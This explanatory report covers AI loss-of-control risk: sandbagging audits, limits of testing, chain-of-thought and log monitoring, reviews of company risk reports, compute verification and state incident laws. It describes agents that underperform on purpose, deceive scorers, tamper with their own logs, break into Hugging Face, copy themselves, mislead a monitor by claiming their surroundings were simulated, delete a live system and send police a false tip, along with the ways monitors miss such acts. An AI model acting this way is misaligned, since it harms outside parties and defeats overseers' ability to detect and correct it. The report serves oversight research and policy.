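*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* compared several other methods in a contest. One team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others to keep their full performance while looking suspicious. A second team couldn't reliably tell which were which. Further training on the test task recovered hidden ability best, and a single correct example was enough. But it also raised the scores of some models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was underperforming deliberately.

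That weakness matters less to a regulator than to an investigator, because a regulator checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should use the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one. The more serious limitation is that researchers had trained these models to underperform, so a model that began underperforming on its own might respond differently to further training. In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* described existing models as unlikely to evade even basic monitoring for sandbagging.

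### Testers who miss a model's full ability

A model can also score below its actual ability because testers asked the wrong questions, gave it poor tools or stopped too early. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

An earlier study picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them to measure evaluation awareness in every model. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08, though GPT-5.4's score barely changed. Nobody could have known in advance which models the fixed questions would underrate.

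A test can also miss a risk because it allows too few attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting through a firewall on each attempt. A test that allows ten independent attempts has only an 18% chance of recording a success. With 200 attempts, the chance is 98%, and an agent running overnight may have time for that many.

Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance by adjusting prompts and software to it, allowing more time, and training it on similar tasks. This becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Since testers can never show that they have found a model's best performance, a capability test shows only the minimum it can do. This is another reason to set thresholds well short of the red line.

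### Failures too rare for a test

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. If people use the agent a million times a day, that rate still allows up to 300 failures a day.

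| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean record can't establish that. Thirty million runs may be feasible for short conversations but not for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest cyber range was $168 a run. At that price, 30 million runs would cost about $5 billion.

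In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a dangerous response, which can be tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. As they tried more requests, the highest probability they had found rose in a regular pattern. They could extend this pattern to forecast the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many requests, such as 10 million requests from a test of 10,000. This works only if later requests resemble the tested ones. It would also be harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of actions, because the probability then depends on a whole sequence of events.

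A low failure rate can also be misleading if the few failures are very costly. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) estimates the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. The two statistical curves that best fit the data gave very different forecasts for 10,000 times as many sessions. The costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. Testers who see only the common, cheap mistakes can't tell which curve is right. Developers could even make those mistakes rarer while the total harm grew.

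### When 10,000 runs count as 100

The 3/*n* rule overstates the evidence when copies of an agent share a flaw. A file or date that triggers the flaw in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. If the trigger never comes up during testing, 10,000 runs provide no more evidence about the flaw than one run.

Shared tools and messages create a different problem because they let one agent's success cause another's. Suppose testers do 100 runs on each of 100 servers, and any agent that finds a gap in a server's firewall leaves a note for the others on that server. In the extreme case, all the runs on a server succeed or fail together, so the testers have only 100 independent results. If no agent gets out, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent runs would give.

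Failures with a shared cause can also be harder to handle because they can happen all at once. If there are about 300 unrelated failures every day, a large staff might deal with them one at a time. But the average would also be 300 a day if nine days passed without any failures and 3,000 happened on the tenth, when one agent discovered a new way to escape and told the others.

Testers can reduce the problem by varying the servers, tasks and dates, and by wiping shared storage between runs. They should also base their calculation on the number of separate groups instead of the number of runs. But isolating agents from one another removes the interaction that caused so much trouble at OpenAI, so testers also need to run agents as a group and watch what they do.

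### How everyday use differs from a test

People who deploy an agent often give it tools it did not have in the test. If a software company tests its coding agent with a command line and later connects it to email, a calendar and a cloud account, the test provides little evidence of how the agent will use them. Agents can also combine tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so testers who try to check every pair quickly fall behind.

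Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its task in any hour. A one-hour test will almost never reveal this, but over a 100-hour project the chance is about 1%. If a thousand customers each run such a project, about ten will have a failure. The hourly rate may also rise as the agent runs out of legitimate approaches. OpenAI's agents broke rules mostly on tasks they couldn't solve, and a short test may end before an agent reaches that point.

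A third difference is the number of agents working at once. An agent that behaves well alone may act on another agent's message, as one of OpenAI's agents did after reading "GO". Testing one agent can't reveal this, and testing five may not predict what 1,200 would do.

Evaluators try to make tests more like real work by building them from records of actual sessions, and they repeat the tests when a system's tools change. Anthropic's researchers, who use simulated workplaces in some audits, acknowledge that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones".

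### A realistic test can do real damage

Testing an agent on the open internet, with real passwords and real companies in reach, would be the most direct way to close the gap, but outsiders would bear the consequences of every failure. AISI allowed its agents onto the internet, and a volunteer who maintained public software had to fend off one of them. A sealed test protects outsiders, but it may contain more clues that it isn't real, and it gives the agent fewer ways to misbehave.

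Anthropic's four incidents were informative partly because the tests went wrong. The accidental internet connection produced evidence on whether an unreleased model attacking a real company would stop, an experiment no responsible tester would have run deliberately. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) could use only replays and a simulation, which Anthropic's newer models recognised as such.

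Testers can compromise by giving an agent a small amount of real access while people watch closely, for example in a pilot within the developer's own company. This shows how the agent behaves in real work and limits the harm it can do. But the agent may rarely meet the conditions that would lead it to misbehave severely. The pilot also relies on the people watching to notice trouble, which several organisations failed to do in 2026.

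### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The report covered the models the company had as of 15 July.

The argument treats risk as the product of how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its tests have missed severe misalignment that shows up in a broad range of situations. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, though with less confidence. Both judgements rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without being detected.

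In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Tests are least able to find that kind of misalignment. He also notes that much of the evidence that a model lacks covert capabilities comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. He doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch everything, since the company did not notice Claude's attacks on real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

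Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that capabilities or propensities could change suddenly as models grow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument alone would have supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic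 had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The last doubt about the methods is the most important one for a red line. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If a company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating reduces the official's estimate only to about 9%. If the methods would produce a "low" rating only 10% of the time when the risk is high, and the other figure stays the same, the estimate falls to about 1%. The same rating is therefore strong evidence only in the second case. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reason weakens with each more capable model.

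METR's review was also limited, because it was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. METR had already raised the concern about evaluation awareness in March, as its main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6.

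Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't make all its evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish their reasoning.

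Better access would let evaluators see more, but everyone else would still have to trust their judgement. Cotra, one of the researchers who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught a model to do well on them.

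Even when a threshold is defined, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the first review with deeper access, covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts with private data still could not say for certain nearly four months after the date in question.

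### False alarms and missed crossings

Policymakers who rely on these tests may restrict a safe system (a false alarm) or allow a system that has passed the red line to keep running (a missed crossing). A missed crossing is worse, mainly because officials can lift a needless restriction, while a loss of control may be permanent.

If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed crossing and *p* the probability that the system has crossed the line, a restriction is worthwhile on average when:

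p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a needless pause would cost $2 billion and a missed crossing of the red line would cost $200 billion, officials should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds about 1%. A developer deciding alone would probably wait longer, because it would pay most of the cost of a pause, while the public would share the cost of a missed crossing.

But if officials paused a system at every worrying result, most of the pauses could be needless. Suppose they test 100 models in a year, two of which have crossed the line, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. On average, they would get 1.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Pausing a system each time could produce the "crying wolf" effect that Stix and colleagues fear.

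Requiring a second test of the same quality to confirm the alarm before a pause would cut false alarms to about one a year, but it would also raise the share of dangerous models that avoid a pause from 20% to 36% if the two tests made their errors independently. Officials could soften this trade-off by requiring the developer to cut a model's network access after the first alarm, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, and ordering a pause only after the second. A second test helps less if the model recognises both as tests, so the two should differ as much as possible. The second could, for instance, examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

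## How could running AI systems be watched for it?

Testing covers only a small part of what an agent will do. Once the agent is in use, people can observe its behaviour instead of predicting it, if they look in the right place. Bollinger and colleagues found a large gap between the testing of models and the monitoring of systems in use. They describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

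Each observer sees a different part of what an agent does:

| Who watches | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | Logins, network traffic and changes to servers | Harmful acts that use permitted access |
| The developer's AI monitors | The agent's written reasoning and its actions | Motives the agent doesn't write down |
| Victims and security firms | Intrusions into systems they protect | Who is running the agent |
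| Cloud companies | Payments, traffic and use of chips | What a customer's agent is trying to do |
| Outside analysts | Public posts, code and records | Anything private |
| Other governments | Chips, electricity use and large data centres | How a model behaves |

### Security logs

Ordinary security tools record events such as logins and network connections. These records don't depend on what the agent writes about itself, but an agent with enough access could alter them, so a company needs to store them where the agent can't access them. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the copies its scorers and monitors read.

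It is hard to tell from logs why an agent did something. If the coding agent downloads a file, the log entry looks the same whether the agent is following instructions or evading them. The British agents on the live internet did not break through any technical barrier, and Bhushan considers such cases much harder to catch than an escape. A monitor needs information about both what the agent did and what it had permission to do to recognise such a case.

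OpenAI is adding sensors to individual machines, along with tripwires. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate program has reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. Such a password produces few false alarms, but it exposes an agent only if the agent tries to use it.

### Reading what a model writes before it acts

Most advanced models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI model can monitor this text for signs of trouble. If the coding agent writes that it will use a gap in the firewall to fetch a missing library, the monitor can raise an alarm before any connection appears in the logs.

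A model's written reasoning is useful to monitor because the model uses it to work through a task. An agent planning an intrusion over hundreds of steps has to keep track of what it has tried and what to do next, and it writes much of this down. OpenAI found that its agents were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

However, a model can leave things out of its chain of thought. FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight* describes experiments in which researchers gave models hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A model can use a hint without much reasoning, so these figures probably understate what a monitor could learn about a long and difficult plan. But they do show that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior is only weak evidence that the model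 is behaving well.

According to FoxxeLabs, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have jointly warned that developers could permanently lose the ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. This could happen if training penalises a model for writing about cheating, because the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. It could also happen if developers build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read as text.

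Developers try not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but they sometimes do so by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that several configuration errors caused this in a fraction of its training runs. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software involved.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

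Anthropic tested several monitors on records of three of its incidents. One, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block them. The offline monitor reads records afterwards, and the cyber classifiers block hacking in general.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
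| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of steps | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The 1% figure is the most troubling. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

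The offline monitor detected the incident with the internal research model because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. Nothing in the actions or results alone triggered an alert. It would be safer to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to investigate when either raises an alarm.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a third check. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident without the preceding history, they were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. A monitor that judges each result separately might therefore be less influenced by a story that an agent has built up over hours, but it would miss harm that becomes visible only across many steps.

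The cyber classifiers did well on all three incidents, but they would be useless in a hacking test because they would block it. Auto mode also flags too much to be practical in such a test. It did poorly on the research model's run, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise and the monitor had instructions to permit those.

Blocking an action doesn't always end the attempt. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and auto mode blocked it again. In the product, three blocks in a row bring up a prompt for the user to decide.

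### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught the July attack?

OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, then checked what those safeguards would have done. Its filter for dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, a hacking test, as unsafe. This isn't very informative, because the filter would have flagged agents for doing exactly what OpenAI asked.

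The result for auto-review is more useful. Auto-review uses a second model to check any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks the action or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

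OpenAI made these checks itself, on an incident it already understood, and they don't show how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour. An alert also has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used by its own staff. It has now extended this to training runs and tests of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. The company has also changed what people must do after an alert:

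- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
- If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

Under these targets, a serious case should lead to a pause about an hour after the monitor detects it, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. In Palisade's replication experiment, an hour would have been enough time to make about one new copy.

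Anthropic has built a monitor that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before July, the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. If a company reviews a random 10% of runs and six runs are bad, it has a 53% chance of missing all six.

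Anthropic uses a similar monitor during training, altered so that models don't learn to evade it. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic also requires them to monitor each run continuously and to give the monitor a description of what the agent is allowed to do.

The new monitors partly address Verma's argument that detection has fallen behind containment. But Anthropic's live monitor looks mainly for an agent crossing its boundary, so it might miss one that uses legitimate access badly, as Amazon's coding agent did.

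A case from July illustrates the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases but did not mention forms. The model was allowed to use the internet and did not need to hack anything to send the form.

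The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists other quiet violations from tests and everyday work, such as using link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. The company considers these much less severe than its hacking incidents, but it has turned off live internet access for all internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic is using containment to make up for weak detection, which supports Verma's argument.

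Outsiders have also begun to examine the monitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. FoxxeLabs reports that METR researchers also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

### Six real cases and 141 false alarms

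Monitors have the same problem with false alarms as tests, and it is worse when the behaviour they look for is rarer. Anthropic's first review found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model attacked a real organisation. Suppose a monitor would catch 95% of such runs and raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 6 × 0.95 = 5.7

false alarms = 141,000 × 0.001 = 141

share of alarms that are real = 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 141) ≈ 4%

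Someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 96% of the time, so it is easy to become careless. In a similar case at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Checking an alarm properly takes a long time. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one Opus 4.7 agent had taken more than 1,800 actions before it came across the real company. If a person needed two hours for each alarm, the 147 alarms would take about seven working weeks. The same false-alarm rate would produce about 481,000 false alarms across the 481 million records in Anthropic's later search. Even at ten minutes each, checking those would take one person about 40 years of full-time work, so AI has to do most of the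 reading.

A 0.1% false-alarm rate is also harder to achieve for a whole run than for a single action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and the monitor checks each one separately, with independent errors. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, it will flag about 63% of harmless runs. To flag only 0.1% of harmless runs, it could wrongly flag only about one action in a million.

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. If it confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 5.4 real and 1.4 false alarms would remain, so roughly four in five would be real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and they may make the same ones if both read the same misleading reasoning.

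The people who review the remaining alarms need time to investigate, enough technical knowledge to understand what they see, and the authority to stop a run. They also need practice. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and an AI company could similarly mix staged violations into its alarms. It could then estimate how many real violations its reviewers are likely to miss.

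OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts removes some of the pressure, because staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they pause a run. In the example, pausing at every alarm would interrupt about one run in 1,000, which a research team could tolerate. But for a product with a million runs a day, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs daily, and the company would be tempted to make its monitor less sensitive.

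### What victims and cloud companies can see

A victim can discover an attack that the developer has missed, as Hugging Face did. But victims see only what reaches their own systems, and they may not know that an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police system correctly marked the false tip as spam, so nobody passed it on for investigation, and the filter gave Anthropic no warning that its model was misbehaving.

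AI agents are harder to detect when they use other people's passwords or access keys. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack in July, some of OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access keys that their owners had accidentally made public. The agents used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's service and ran a Google search through it. To Hugging Face, this could have looked like ordinary activity by the customers who owned the keys. OpenAI has no evidence that the incident was connected to the July attack.

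When the coding agent rented a server and copied itself there, the hosting company could see the payment, the traffic and the workload, but none of these would look unusual for a customer who pays $400. Cloud companies also see activity across many customers, so the hosting company might notice if hundreds of new accounts ran identical software and paid with the same card.

Bollinger and colleagues see the most promise in what they call the inference chokepoint. Inference means running a trained model. The most capable models run on the servers of a few cloud providers, so an agent that uses such a model must send a request there each time it reasons. An unexplained stream of such requests from a hospital's server, for example, could reveal an agent that nobody at the hospital had approved.

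This method works for agents that depend on a model hosted elsewhere, but an agent that carries its own model sends no such requests. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread through four countries in Palisade's experiment, can run on a single suitable chip. The method is therefore least useful against self-copying agents, which are among the hardest to stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise warns that models anyone can download are difficult to monitor, because people can run and modify them with little oversight.

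### Looking for signs in public

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of information that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, satellite photographs and company records. Journalists and human rights investigators use it to document events that governments would rather hide. Bollinger and colleagues asked whether it could also help detect a loss of control over AI. Based on interviews with specialists, they adapted a method that security analysts use to profile hackers.

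They described two kinds of threat. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources on its own. In June 2026, they thought this would require abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. They considered the second more urgent because AI systems could already do it.

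Bollinger and colleagues then listed 12 signs that analysts could look for and rated each one. These are six of them:

| Sign | How feasible it is to observe | How useful it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users in which an AI disobeys or manipulates them | High | High |
| An agent doing far more than its task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High |
| Requests to companies that host AI models | Medium | High |
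| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records and budgets that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already looks for the first sign in conversations that people have shared publicly, and has documented hundreds of incidents. Its count doesn't reliably show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only behaviour that a user noticed and chose to post. People can also edit a conversation or provoke the behaviour for attention.

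The second sign describes the Hugging Face attack well, since the agents used great skill to pass a test. To control the servers they had broken into, the agents left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, which their software checked every five seconds. An analyst could in principle have found the dataset, but would have needed a reason to pick it out from the rest of the site.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records belong to AI and cloud companies. They also acknowledge that the signs they use have not been checked against confirmed cases. They say infrastructure can be monitored without the companies' cooperation, but rate the chance of observing copies on other machines as low unless a regulator provides access. Public information is therefore unlikely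 to be enough to detect the runaway copies that most concern policymakers.

The method's main advantage is its independence from developers, who may be slow to disclose an embarrassing incident. An outside group can publish what it finds. Bollinger and colleagues want an international network of such groups, funded from outside the AI industry, and want cloud companies to share data with it.

Someone also has to decide when scattered reports add up to an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs of a loss of control. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The scale would help officials compare reports, but it reflects only the incidents people detect. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, could not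 have raised the level until August. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to place on the scale, because it began in a test but damaged a real company. RAND found that developers' safety policies set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

### What one government could check about another

Anthropic wants AI companies to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing development together. If such an agreement covered rival countries, each government would need evidence that the others were complying, and physical things are the easiest to check.

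Advanced AI chips are a good starting point for monitoring because only a few companies make them. Governments could keep a register of who bought each chip, and inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips. The register would not include chips that were smuggled or made in secret. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity and cooling, which satellites and power companies can help reveal.

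Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of power. As a rough example, suppose a run needs 10²⁶ computing operations, the level used in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and does useful work 40% of the time, completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts.

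Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre serving millions of customers can look much like one training a model, especially if the training uses reinforcement learning, which involves running the model many times. A developer could declare each training run and save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the run to check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. The developer would have to let inspectors work with its most valuable secrets, and the method would not reveal undeclared runs.

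Even a perfect check would show only that a model exists and roughly how much computing power went into it, not whether people can control it. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. An inspector counting chips would have had no reason to prefer either version.

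In a second experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary version never did. A model's access can also change after an inspection, for instance when a customer gives it a cloud password.

This kind of verification can miss small systems. A runaway copy on a single chip would use about one 29,000th of the computing hardware in the example. Satellites and power meters can't detect that, so governments would still depend on warnings from cloud companies, victims and other governments.

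Inspectors could test control more directly by having an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action, then measuring how long the company took to notice and stop every copy. This would require access to the company's live systems, which a government would be reluctant to give to a rival government. An independent body, or each country's own regulator, could run the test and share only the result, but the rival government would then have to trust whoever ran it.

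## Which laws and company rules draw the line, and what follows when it is crossed?

California and New York have passed laws that mention loss of control of an AI model. Both require developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents to the state, but neither forbids building a model that people might be unable to control. The European Union expects developers to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, and a bill in the US Congress would ban some systems outright.

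### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training, and its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

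- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

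A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define loss of control, but its harm condition limits how often the definition will matter. Suppose an agent copies itself to thousands of machines, nobody can remove it for a month, and the clean-up costs $900 million. If nobody is hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, the developer may have nothing to report. The developer must file a report if one of those machines is in a hospital and its failure injures a patient.

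The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, though members of the public can also send reports. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the report and may share it with other parts of government, but the law doesn't give the office power to stop the model.

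A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

SB 53 also gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

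### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. An incident counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm followed, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate copies California's four kinds of incident and its requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The final act also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections,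 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York is stricter about time, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This works as a register rather than a licence, because the developer does not have to show that the model is safe.

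### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The order can pressure states but can't repeal their laws.

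Congress could do that, and members of both chambers have drafted bills. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed suspending state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

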